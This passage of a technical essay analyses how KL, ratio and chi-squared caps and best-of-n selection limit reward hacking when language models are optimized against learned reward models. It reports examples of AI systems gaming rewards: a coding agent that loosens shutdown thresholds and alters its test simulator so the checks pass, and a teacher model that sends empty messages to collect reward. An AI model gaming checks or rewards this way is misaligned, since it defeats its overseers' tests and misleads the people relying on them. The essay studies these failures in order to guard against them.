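The same rarity makes it impossible to establish the maximum ratio by sampling. Suppose the base model gives some answer with a probability of one in a trillion and the tuned model gives it with a probability of one in a million. The answer's ratio is a million, but it has a 99% chance of not appearing in 10,000 samples from the tuned model. If none of those samples has a ratio above 40, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence that outputs with higher ratios make up less than about 0.03% of what the tuned model produces on those prompts. The samples do not bound how large those higher ratios are.

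The figure for an outcome filter falls in between, because the fraction f sets a limit only when imitation is perfect and luck has not distorted the selection. So when the system includes training, one of the ratios to be multiplied is unknown.

### Checking outputs before release

The designer doesn't need to know that factor if software checks every output as the system runs. A language model assigns a probability to each token it produces, so the software can calculate how likely a finished answer was under the tuned model and under the base policy, and withhold the answer if the ratio of the first to the second is too high. The comparison covers filtering and fine-tuning together because it uses the final weights. It requires keeping a copy of the base policy, which for a filtered system means an imitator trained on all the demonstrations.

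Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, developed this kind of check to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works. They call a model k-near access-free if, for every protected work, its output distribution stays within k bits of a "safe" model that never had access to that work. The distance can be either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the maximum probability ratio. If the base policy is the safe model, k is a departure budget, and k bits correspond to a factor of 2ᵏ.

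They propose two ways of enforcing the limit:

- The rejection rule draws an answer from the tuned model, releases it if its ratio is at most a threshold c, and otherwise draws again.
- The smoothed rule releases an answer over the threshold with a probability of c divided by its ratio, so an answer at twice the threshold has a 50% chance.

Redrawing can raise the final ratio above the threshold c. If a fraction ν of draws passes the check, the system needs 1/ν draws on average, and every released answer becomes 1/ν times as likely as it would be without redrawing. The final ratio is therefore at most c/ν. If the threshold is the median ratio, for example, half of the draws pass, so the limit doubles to 2c and the average number of draws doubles to two.

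Policy B from the router example shows the difference between the rules. It made the harmful padded answer five times as likely as under the base. If the designer wants a maximum ratio of 2, the smoothed rule needs a threshold of 1.875 to allow for the redraws.

| | Brief | Complete | Padded | Share of draws released | Maximum ratio | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy B unchecked | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 100% | 5 | 0.80 |
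| Rejection, threshold 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 90% | 1.04 | 2.00 |
| Smoothed, threshold 1.875 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 93.75% | 2 | 1.52 |

The rejection rule did better here because the answer over the threshold happened to be the harmful one. It would also have completely removed an excellent answer if fine-tuning had made that answer five times as likely. The smoothed rule keeps as much of each answer's probability as the threshold allows.

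The share released varies from prompt to prompt, so the limit c/ν varies too. A designer who wants a fixed limit can sample from the base policy when a draw fails the check, instead of redrawing. Accepted draws then contribute at most c times an answer's base probability, and the replacement samples add at most the base probability itself, so the maximum ratio can't exceed c + 1, however many draws fail.

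If selection follows, its factor counts against the same cap. To keep the system within a ratio of 64 while using best-of-8, the designer must hold each candidate to a ratio of 8 before the reward model chooses among them. Checking only the winner against the tuned model's probability would miss the factor that selection adds.

Vyas and colleagues tested the rejection rule on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, plus many copies of two other pictures that stood in for copyrighted works. Without the rule, the model reproduced both. They also trained two models on separate halves of the data, with each of the two pictures in only one half, so that one model had never seen it. With a limit of 500 bits, 96.5% of images passed, and none of 2,000 released images was a copy.

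The allowance for redraws added only log₂(1/0.965), or about 0.05 bits, but 500 bits is a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰. A limit that large can still meaningfully restrict exact copying, because Vyas and colleagues estimate that a model without access to a particular picture would produce it with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. A help desk could not use such a limit to restrict an action that its human agents take once in a million calls. The check worked in practice because the copied pictures had far higher ratios than the others, so a threshold separated the two groups.

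### A running account

Checking only finished answers wastes work when a long answer fails at the end. The alternative is to adjust the model's probabilities at every token. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) does this while keeping a running total of KL divergence, again to prevent copying. The method combines a "risky" model trained on mixed sources with a safe model trained only on openly licensed text. For a departure budget, the tuned model would take the place of the risky model, and the base would take the place of the safe one.

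At each token, the method takes a weighted geometric mean of the safe and risky models' probabilities and rescales it to sum to one. It chooses the weights that keep the result as close as possible to the risky model while keeping the result's KL divergence from the safe model within the current allowance. If the risky model is already within the allowance, the method uses it unchanged.

The method adds a fixed allowance to the account at each token and deducts the divergence actually used. With an allowance of 0.05 nats per token, an answer that used 0.01 nats at each of its first 10 tokens would have 0.45 nats available for the eleventh. The account can also start below zero, because the method deducts the average log ratio of the five prompt tokens whose probability under the risky model is highest relative to the safe one. A prompt that quotes the opening of a famous novel therefore makes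 the system sample from the safe model alone at first.

The KL divergence of the whole answer's distribution is guaranteed never to exceed the total budget, less any starting debt. Adding the deductions is correct here, as with best-of-2 at every step, because each deduction uses the text the combined system has actually generated. The limit still applies only to an average, but He and colleagues also built a version that limits the maximum ratio at each token, and those limits multiply into one for the whole answer. This version achieved a better balance between fluency and copying than the KL version, but a worse balance between factual accuracy and copying.

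Tests of the KL version paired Llama 3.1 70B, a risky model with 70 billion parameters, with a safe model with 1.8 billion. At settings that removed at least three-quarters of the excess copying, the combined system scored up to 0.53 for factual accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 for the safe model alone. Carrying unused allowance forward worked better than a fixed limit per token or a single lump sum, which lets the risky model run freely until the budget is gone.

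These budgets were large compared with what best-of-n uses. The smallest allowance tested was 0.1 per token for up to 200 tokens, or 20 in total, while best-of-60,000 uses about 10 nats. The experiment therefore shows that keeping a running total can reduce copying, but not how much quality remains under a cap of a few nats.

The method generated text about 1.1 times slower than the large model alone and needed 2.6% more arithmetic. The overhead was low because the safe model was much smaller than the large one. A base policy is usually the same size as the model tuned from it, so enforcing a departure budget would roughly double the arithmetic. In He and colleagues' comparison, a different method that runs the 70-billion-parameter model twice for every token took twice as long.

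A limit on each answer is also not enough when a user can ask many questions. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) points out that *near access-freeness* guarantees nothing about outputs combined across prompts, and proves that a model can meet the definition and still enable verbatim copying. Because the ratios multiply, twenty answers that each stay within a ratio of 2 can together form a conversation about a million times as likely as under the base. A designer who wants to cap the whole conversation has to keep a running total of the departure across answers.

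## What a cap on departure guarantees about rare harms

A ratio cap limits every output separately, while a KL cap limits only an average, so they protect very differently against harms that the base policy almost never causes. Neither cap gives more assurance than the base policy itself does.

### The R-fold bound

Let c(y) be the harm that output y does, in any unit, with zero for a harmless output. Suppose that no output is more than R times as likely under the new policy as under the base, so π(y) ≤ R · π₀(y) for every y. Multiplying both sides by c(y) and adding up over all outputs gives

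average harm under π = Σ π(y) · c(y) ≤ R · Σ π₀(y) · c(y) = R · average harm under π₀

The designer doesn't have to know which outputs are harmful, and the proof doesn't use the reward model. If c is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for the rest, the average harm is the probability of harm, so that probability can rise by at most a factor of R.

The bound requires harm to be nonnegative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. The bound therefore applies to harm but not to overall quality, in which benefits offset harms.

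A quantilizer satisfies the condition with R = 1/q, and the harm can reach the bound. In the router example, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 raised the share of padded answers from 2% to 20%.

Capping the maximum ratio at R is the loosest condition that guarantees no possible harm becomes more than R times as likely. If some output becomes more than R times as likely, so does any harm that only this output causes.

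### The same divergence with very different risks

If the base policy causes some serious harm once in a million answers, best-of-64 causes it at most 64 times in a million, even if the reward model gives the harmful answer its highest score. When no two answers tie in reward, best-of-64 has a KL divergence of 3.17 nats from the base policy.

Another policy could use the same 3.17 nats to give the harmful answer with probability a, and otherwise answer as the base does when it is harmless. If p is the base probability of the harm, the divergence is

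KL = a · ln(a/p) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − p))

With a = 0.272, the first part is 3.40 and the second is −0.23, for a total of 3.17 nats. The harm occurs in about 27% of this policy's answers, 272,000 times as often as in the base's. This is the worst case, because changing the relative probabilities of the harmless answers would use up some of the allowed divergence.

An optimizer can arrive at exactly this policy. Suppose the reward model scores all harmless answers equally but overrates the harmful one by 12.8 times the penalty strength β, which is 6.4 points when β is 0.5. The exponential tilt is then the 27% policy, so no policy with the same divergence has a higher proxy score.

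A KL cap alone would have to be about 0.0002 nats to hold the probability of the harm to 64 in a million. Even best-of-2 can have a KL divergence of up to 0.19 nats.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In that example, one mistaken score was moderately too high. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reward models whose errors have no practical upper limit. It treats the proxy score as true quality plus an error, and examines how likely very large errors are under the base. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Financial returns are a familiar example.

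They prove that if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the base as close to zero as one likes. The construction raises the total probability of outputs scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for a fixed c. Each of these outputs scores more than t, so together they add at least about c points to the average. The divergence is at most about c/t times the logarithm of one over their total probability under the base policy. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards zero as t rises.

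For a numerical example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. The average error is then 2.

| Threshold | Probability of exceeding it under the base | New probability | Average error | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 22 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 22 | 0.00015 |

In the second row, 99,999 answers in 100,000 are distributed almost exactly as before. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true quality is light-tailed, its average must return to the base policy's as the divergence shrinks. The rise in score is then almost entirely error. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although optimization fails to improve quality without necessarily making it worse.

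A ratio cap keeps the average error from rising without limit. With a cap of 64, the average error in this example can't exceed 16, which a policy would reach by choosing only from the 1/64 of outputs with the largest errors. But the cap doesn't ensure that optimization is useful. When errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting only outputs above an ever higher score also brings average quality back to the base level.

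Light-tailed errors are less dangerous. If the probability of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ, adding c points this way would take about c nats of KL divergence for any high threshold t. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality itself has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises average quality without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, though. In their example without it, mediocre answers get noisy scores and all others get accurate ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the answers with extremely high scores are mediocre ones with large positive errors.

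Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a 7-billion-parameter chat model were roughly normally distributed, which is light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would use 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. They couldn't search every possible text, but the result suggests that heavy tails don't explain the overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think a dependence between error and quality probably caused it.

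A bounded score prevents unlimited errors, but it can fail to distinguish large losses from even larger ones. If a stock-trading agent's reward stops falling beyond some loss, the agent has no reason to avoid larger losses.

### Bounded errors

Suppose the error, meaning the proxy score minus true quality, always lies within a range of width B. A new policy can change the average error by at most B times the share of probability it moves from some outputs to others. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits that share to √(KL/2), so

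rise in average error ≤ B · √(KL/2)

The cap limits how far the proxy score can drift from true quality, but it doesn't guarantee that true quality improves. The gain in true quality is the gain in proxy score minus the rise in error. As with the exponential tilt, a small departure can raise the proxy score by at most about σ · √(2 · KL), where σ is the standard deviation of base scores. The bound on the rise in error also grows with √KL, so tightening the cap shrinks both. The bound guarantees a gain only if σ is more than half of B.

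In the router example, the errors are 0, −1 and 13, so B is 14, while σ is only 0.54. Policy B gained 0.13 points of proxy score with a divergence of 0.0845 nats. The bound allows the average error to rise by up to 2.88, so it guarantees only that true quality falls by no more than 2.75. True quality actually fell by 0.94. Beyond 2 nats, the bound exceeds B and adds no information.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, also gives an upper bound that grows with distance but, like Gao and colleagues, warns against comparing methods by distance alone. A reward model that scores every output ten points too high makes large errors, but they are harmless at any distance because it still ranks the outputs correctly.

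### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence lies between the two measures in the departure budget. It is the new policy's average ratio, minus one:

χ² = Σ π(y) · π(y)/π₀(y) − 1

Per unit of probability, an output that becomes a million times as likely adds only twice as much to the KL divergence as one that becomes a thousand times as likely, but it adds a thousand times as much to the chi-squared divergence.

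Best-of-64 without ties has a chi-squared divergence of 31.3. Each cap in the table equals the level that best-of-64 reaches, and the table shows the highest probability of harm that any policy within that cap could reach.

| Base probability of the harm | Ratio cap of 64 | Chi-squared cap of 31.3 | KL cap of 3.17 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.4% | 18% | 56% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0064% | 0.56% | 27% |
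| 1 in a trillion | 0.0000000064% | 0.00056% | 13% |

Between the last two rows, the harm becomes a million times rarer under the base. The limit from the ratio cap falls by the same factor, the limit from chi-squared falls by a factor of a thousand, and the limit from KL only halves.

A cap on chi-squared also limits the effect of reward errors that the designer can measure. If ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base policy's outputs, its average error on the new policy's outputs is at most ε · √(1 + χ²). The designer can estimate ε from the base policy's outputs, without testing the reward model on strange ones. The quantity 1 + χ² is the coverage that appeared earlier in the theory of best-of-n.

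Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) base their argument on this quantity in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They argue that the usual KL penalty is too weak to stop a model from exploiting answers that are scarce in the preference data. Their method, χPO, changes one line of Direct Preference Optimization to add a chi-squared penalty to the objective. The amount of data χPO needs to compete with a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. Methods without such a safeguard need data that cover every policy the model might learn. The guarantee concerns average reward under a standard model of human preferences, so it doesn't limit any particular rare harm.

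Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation r between proxy score and true quality under the base policy. They prove that

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

where each σ is a standard deviation under the base. If the right-hand side is positive, true quality has improved. They point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that optimization can make it positive.

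In the router example, the correlation is only 0.13. Weighting the demonstrations by their scores, as in an earlier example, guarantees a gain of 0.04 in true quality, and the actual gain was 0.09. For policy B, however, the bound allows a loss of up to 4.9. The guarantee also covers only average quality, and weighting by score raised that average while nearly doubling the share of harmful padded answers. The designer must measure true quality on a sample of base outputs to know r.

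Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five environments, including a chatbot and a simulated diabetes patient whose insulin the policy controls. The chatbot's true reward came from a larger reward model. In the patient environment, they compared a penalty on changes in the policy's choice of action with a penalty on changes in how often it reaches each combination of situation and action. These two penalties are the same for a chatbot that gives single answers. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method, and higher is better.

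| Method | Chatbot | Glucose control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| KL on situations and actions | same as on actions | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on situations and actions | same as on actions | −47.6 |

Chi-squared did slightly better than KL for the chatbot, but the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between the KL runs. For the patient, the choice of divergence mattered much less than what the penalty measured. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the actions, but eventually takes glucose far outside the healthy range. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the same framework, and a weaker correlation still calls for a stronger penalty.

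### Unfamiliar situations

All these caps measure departure from a model of human behaviour, which may differ from what people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this difference can make a KL cap fail in situations the demonstrations don't cover.

Imitation training makes the model give a reasonable probability to everything people did, but it does much less to rule out things they would never do. Suppose human agents never erase a router's settings, but the imitator does so once in a thousand answers. Averaged over human behaviour, their divergence is only 0.001 nats, so the imitator looks almost perfect. A fine-tuned policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the human agents.

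Their main theorem concerns a Bayesian imitator, which keeps many hypotheses about the demonstrator and weights them by initial plausibility and fit to the data. In the idealized version they study, each hypothesis is a computer program, and every extra bit of length halves its initial weight. Any hypothesis about how people behave has a slightly longer variant in which they behave the same way until a particular event first happens, and then do whatever earns the highest reward. The two hypotheses make identical predictions before the event, so data from before it can't distinguish them.

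If the longer program needs only 20 extra bits, a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, it has about a millionth of the original's weight. A policy that switches to reward-seeking after the event then has a divergence of at most 20 · ln 2, or 13.9 nats, and this bound doesn't grow however long the policy continues. A ratio cap of 64 would be much stricter. If the imitator gives the switch a probability of one in a million, the capped policy could switch with a probability of at most 64 in a million.

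More demonstrations help very little. As they cover more events, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, so the switch requires a larger departure. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

They looked for similar behaviour in a real language model, Mixtral 8x7B. One copy played a teacher in a written conversation, and a second copy played the student. The teacher earned a reward when a small classifier judged the student's replies to be positive in tone. They used a network design, rather than a penalty, to keep the total KL divergence of each 256-token conversation within 10 or 20 nats.

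The teacher learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so when both stayed silent, the teacher quickly collected many such rewards. The teacher's policy used much of its budget on the first few empty replies, after which the base model itself assigned high probability to further silence. With a budget of 20 nats, the policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies.

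GPT-3.5 Turbo, as judge, preferred the base model's teaching to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat policy gave empty replies about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat policy gave them more often, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch total divergence rather than divergence per token. They also doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 training conversations, the frequency that corresponds to 10 nats.

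The experiment used one model and a deliberately crude reward, and the result was bad but not catastrophic. The experiment supports the idea that an optimizer can push an imitator into a simple pattern unlike human behavior with only a small departure from the original model, but it doesn't test the theorem's assumption that strategies for earning nearly the maximum reward are simple.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator, because changing the measure of distance would not fix a misplaced base. Their design comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The imitator considers every sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. If the true demonstrator is among the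 plausible hypotheses, any policy that meets a KL cap measured from this imitator also meets the same cap measured from the demonstrator. The requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody yet knows how to approximate the method in a large language model.

### When the R-fold bound gives little protection

The cap limits a harm's probability to at most R times the imitator's probability, p, so the guarantee is more useful when p is low. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing once R reaches 1/p. For the padded router answer, which has a base probability of 2%, that happens at R = 50. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* notes that people tolerate some bad events with a 10% chance and keep most truly devastating ones below 1%. If a designer knows only that a disaster's probability is below 1%, a ratio cap of 100 guarantees nothing.

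The designer can choose R by dividing the highest tolerable probability of harm by the base probability. If one in 10,000 is tolerable and the base rate is one in a million, R can be as high as 100 for all stages together. Showing with 95% confidence that the base rate is no higher than one in a million takes about 3 million independent base outputs with no cases of the harm. The number of calls also matters, since over 10 million calls a one-in-a-million harm is expected about 10 times under the base and up to 640 times under a cap of 64.

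Malicious and mistaken demonstrations also count as trusted behaviour under the cap. Suppose one help-desk transcript in 10,000 comes from an agent who tricks customers into revealing their passwords. A system with a ratio cap of 64 could do this in up to 0.64% of its answers, and may well approach that limit if those transcripts are fluent and friendly enough to score highly. Honest mistakes can be worse because they are more common. If 3% of agents give outdated instructions that damage one kind of router, the same cap would let the system give those instructions every time. Removing known bad transcripts before training is much less disruptive than tightening the cap, because it barely changes the probability of any other answer.

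The proof also assumes that an output does the same harm whichever policy produced it. One adviser recommending a small company's shares does little damage, but a system that gives a million customers the same recommendation could move the price. The harm function would then change, so the bound would no longer apply. *Embedded Agency* raises the more general question of where a trusted distribution is supposed to come from.

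### The cost of a tight cap

A tight cap protects against harm partly by preventing useful changes, so some designers might prefer to improve the reward model and optimize freely. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that making the reward model good enough for this would take an impractical amount of information if the agent is sufficiently capable. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes without regard to the actions that led to them. In one example, a power company rewards a coding agent for fewer outages and for code that passes simulated safety tests. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass.

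They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best result of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes, which is usually useless but benign. The lower one is roughly what a highly capable agent achieves by pursuing an arbitrary goal. Their theorem gives the minimum information about the designer's wishes that the reward must contain to avoid catastrophe:

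information in bits ≥ D / attainability

Attainability is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried. D measures the gap between the safety threshold and the lower baseline. With the threshold at 0.5, the lower baseline at 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, D is 2.33 bits and the minimum is 2.3 million bits. That is about 0.3 megabytes, which a developer could easily supply.

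Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers for a real coding agent, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion depends on these estimates, which don't come from the theorem. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little if outcomes within a group are attainable in the same circumstances.

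They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, a result in favour of caps. If some of the equally promising uninformed policies are in fact better than others, then however little information the designer can provide, some combination of reward function and strength of KL-penalized optimization does better than the best uninformed policy. The result doesn't show which strength to use or that a particular reward model will help. It also starts from an uninformed policy, such as an untrained network, rather than one trained to imitate people.

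*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more pessimistic about limiting optimization, including through quantilizers. It expects a significant loss of performance because the limit restricts all of an agent's planning and action, and it doubts that the method is worth that loss. The loss is small when good outputs are already common, as in the router example. But if the base policy solved a problem once in a million attempts, a ratio cap of 2 would limit the success rate to two in a million.

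## Combining fine-tuning with selection: quality gained and compute spent

A cap on the total departure doesn't determine how much of it each stage should use. A system can combine fine-tuning with best-of-n, and both can optimize against the same reward model. Whether the combination is worth the compute depends on how much best-of-n adds to fine-tuning and how many requests the system will answer.

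### An early comparison with human judges

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to answer open-ended questions by searching the web through a text-based browser. They first trained the models to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human choices between pairs of answers. They fine-tuned the imitation model against the reward model using PPO with a KL penalty. They also sampled up to 64 answers from the imitation model and kept the one the reward model scored highest.

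In comparisons of 175-billion-parameter models, people preferred the best-of-64 answer to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time. They preferred the RL model's answer to the imitation model's single answer 58% of the time. RL followed by selection did little better than selection alone.

The reward model would score the best of 64 answers higher than a fresh one 98.5% of the time, but people preferred it only 68% of the time. Some of the difference comes from errors in the reward model, and some from people disagreeing about answers of similar quality.

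Nakano and colleagues scaled their scores so that a one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred. On this scale, best-of-64 gained about 0.75 points and RL gained about 0.32. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the imitation model's score by about 0.13, so matching the gain from best-of-64 with more demonstrations alone would take nearly six doublings, if that trend continued.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why selection did better than RL:

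- Selection used far more compute per question, and more attempts may help in themselves.
- The web is unpredictable. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more sites and judge what it found afterwards.
- The reward model had learned mostly from answers by imitation models and best-of-n, so it may have been harder for selection to exploit than for RL.
- RL has settings that need tuning, and best-of-n doesn't.

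WebGPT could only send search queries and follow links, so 64 browsing sessions had almost no effect on the outside world.

The paper gives two possible reasons why RL added so little once selection was in use. Both stages used the same reward model, so selection favoured the same mistakes that RL had already made more common. RL also reduces entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different answers. Choosing the best of 64 candidates gains little if they are much alike.

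The size of RL's own advantage over imitation depended on the starting point. Careful tuning of the imitation model closed much of the gap that the researchers had originally seen.

### Fewer different answers after RL

Later studies measured the loss of variety on problems with checkable answers, usually by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yang Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after RL. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) report in *The Best of N Worlds* that RL raised pass@1, but the base model did better when k was large.

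Bagirov and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a 7-billion-parameter programming model with GRPO, rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | CodeContests, 1 attempt | CodeContests, 128 attempts | LiveCodeBench, 1 attempt | LiveCodeBench, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 21.1 | 54.1 | 21.1 | 51.0 |
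| After RL | 25.7 | 51.6 | 26.8 | 49.3 |

The losses at 128 attempts are small; 2.5 points is about seven of the 276 CodeContests test problems. But the RL model started well ahead and lost its entire lead.

A model can improve on average while becoming worse for selection. Suppose a base model solves one problem 40% of the time and another 5% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. The average success rate of a single attempt doubles, from 22.5% to 45%. With 64 attempts and a perfect checker, both models solve the first problem almost every time, but the base model solves the second 96% of the time and the RL model only 6% of the time.

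The exponential tilt would not cause this loss, because with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, it never lowers the chance of a correct answer on any problem. Real training, however, learns only from the answers it samples. Bagirov and colleagues drew 8 answers per problem in their main experiments. If the model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, a batch of 8 has only a 4% chance of containing a correct answer. Training on easier problems can then make that solution even rarer, with no correct sample to counteract the change.

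Pass@k measures the accuracy of a selector that always picks a correct answer when one exists. When a learned reward model selects from 128 samples, a correct answer helps only if it gets the highest score. The base model's advantage at large k is therefore an upper limit on what a real selector could recover, and a weak reward model might recover none of it.

### Training a model for later selection

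If a system will choose among k samples, the developer can train the model to improve the best of the k samples instead of the average sample. Bagirov and colleagues do this by maximizing max@k, the expected highest reward among k samples. They sample a batch of answers and, for every group of k within it, credit each member with the group's highest reward.

Suppose a batch has four answers with rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and k is 2. RL makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

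| Reward | Relative to average, ordinary RL | Relative to average, max@2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.425 | −0.067 |
| 0.2 | −0.225 | −0.067 |
| 0.5 | +0.075 | −0.017 |
| 1 | +0.575 | +0.150 |

Ordinary RL encourages the answer with a reward of 0.5 because it is slightly better than average. Training for max@2 slightly discourages it, because the highest rewards in its three pairs are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which give it slightly less credit than the four answers receive on average. Max@2 training treats the two worst answers equally, since neither raises the highest reward in a pair with a better answer.

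RL systems often update the model several times on one batch, so the later updates use samples from a slightly outdated policy. Bagirov and colleagues add an approximate correction for this and compare their method with four other ways of training for selection. The next table gives the average best reward, in per cent, for the untrained model and their method.

| Test | Untrained, 1 sample | Trained, 1 sample | Untrained, best of 128 | Trained, best of 128 |
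|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 31.7 | 37.0 | 71.0 | 71.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.6 | 33.8 | 59.8 | 61.6 |
| LiveBench | 15.8 | 18.4 | 24.1 | 27.8 |
| CodeForces | 6.1 | 8.0 | 22.6 | 25.5 |
| MBPP | 7.0 | 14.6 | 61.9 | 71.0 |

Their method improved both measures on every test, although the gain at 128 samples was under two points on the first two tests. The other four methods all fell below the untrained model at 128 samples on CodeContests and LiveCodeBench. Training for the best of several samples therefore doesn't guarantee that the samples stay varied.

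*Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) extends the idea to imitation and to other selection rules. The method treats selection as a transformation of the model's probabilities and trains the model so that the transformed version does well. In practice, this changes how much each training example counts.

For imitation followed by N attempts, their weight for an example depends on p, the model's current probability of giving the correct answer:

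weight = N · p · (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

With N = 64, an answer the model gives 1% of the time gets 72% of its ordinary weight, and one it gives 5% of the time gets 13%. An answer it gives half the time gets essentially none, because 64 attempts would almost certainly find it. For RL followed by best-of-N, the weight is N·tᴺ⁻¹, where t is the fraction of answers that score lower. When scores don't tie, this matches the ratio of an answer's probability under best-of-N to its probability in a single sample.

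Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to succeed within 64 attempts produced a higher pass@64 than ordinary imitation training (67.6% versus 59.8%) but a lower pass@1 (13.5% versus 15.8%). The two methods performed about equally at 8 attempts. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, training the model to succeed within 16 attempts raised the success rate at 32 attempts from 35.8% to 40.0%. The standard errors were around two percentage points, so the reinforcement learning gain in particular is uncertain.

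The trade-off was sharper when Ousherovitch and Tewari trained a protein-generating model to produce sequences that offset the water-repelling properties of a given protein. With ordinary RL, the average reward was 7.26 for one sample and 8.31 for the best of eight. Training for best-of-4 lowered the single-sample average to 5.82 but raised the best-of-eight average to 9.61.

A model trained this way may therefore continue to need several samples per request, because a single sample can be worse than one from an ordinary model. The rewards in both studies came from program tests, known answers or a formula. With a learned reward model, encouraging unusual answers could also lead to selecting more answers that were mistakenly scored too highly.

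### The limit set by preference data

If every stage relies on one set of human preferences, the amount of information in those preferences limits what all the stages can achieve together. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive such a limit for a simplified setting. The true qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer has a probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats,

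average gain in true quality ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The smaller of the two terms in braces sets the limit. The K term comes from the departure budget, because no policy within K nats of the base can raise the average of a normally distributed quality by more than σ·√(2K). This bound has the same form as the earlier formula for small departures, but it holds for departures of any size.

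The other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The developer has no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The best of the relevant answers is on average at most σ·√(2·ln(1 + 2pM)) better than a typical one.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can achieve a gain of at least about 1/√2, or 71%, of this upper limit by choosing about √(2M) answers and comparing every pair, when the budget and the dataset are both large. Random errors in people's choices don't change the form of the law, though more comparisons may be needed before it applies.

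Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons and 1% of answers are relevant to any given prompt. The data term is then ln(2,001), or 7.6 nats, which limits the gain to 3.90σ. If the system's divergence is capped at 3.17 nats, the divergence of best-of-64, the cap is the tighter limit and the gain is at most 2.52σ. Best-of-n reaches 7.6 nats at about n = 5,400. Beyond that point, a higher cap can't raise the limit on the gain, and doubling the comparisons raises it by only 4.5%, to 4.07σ.

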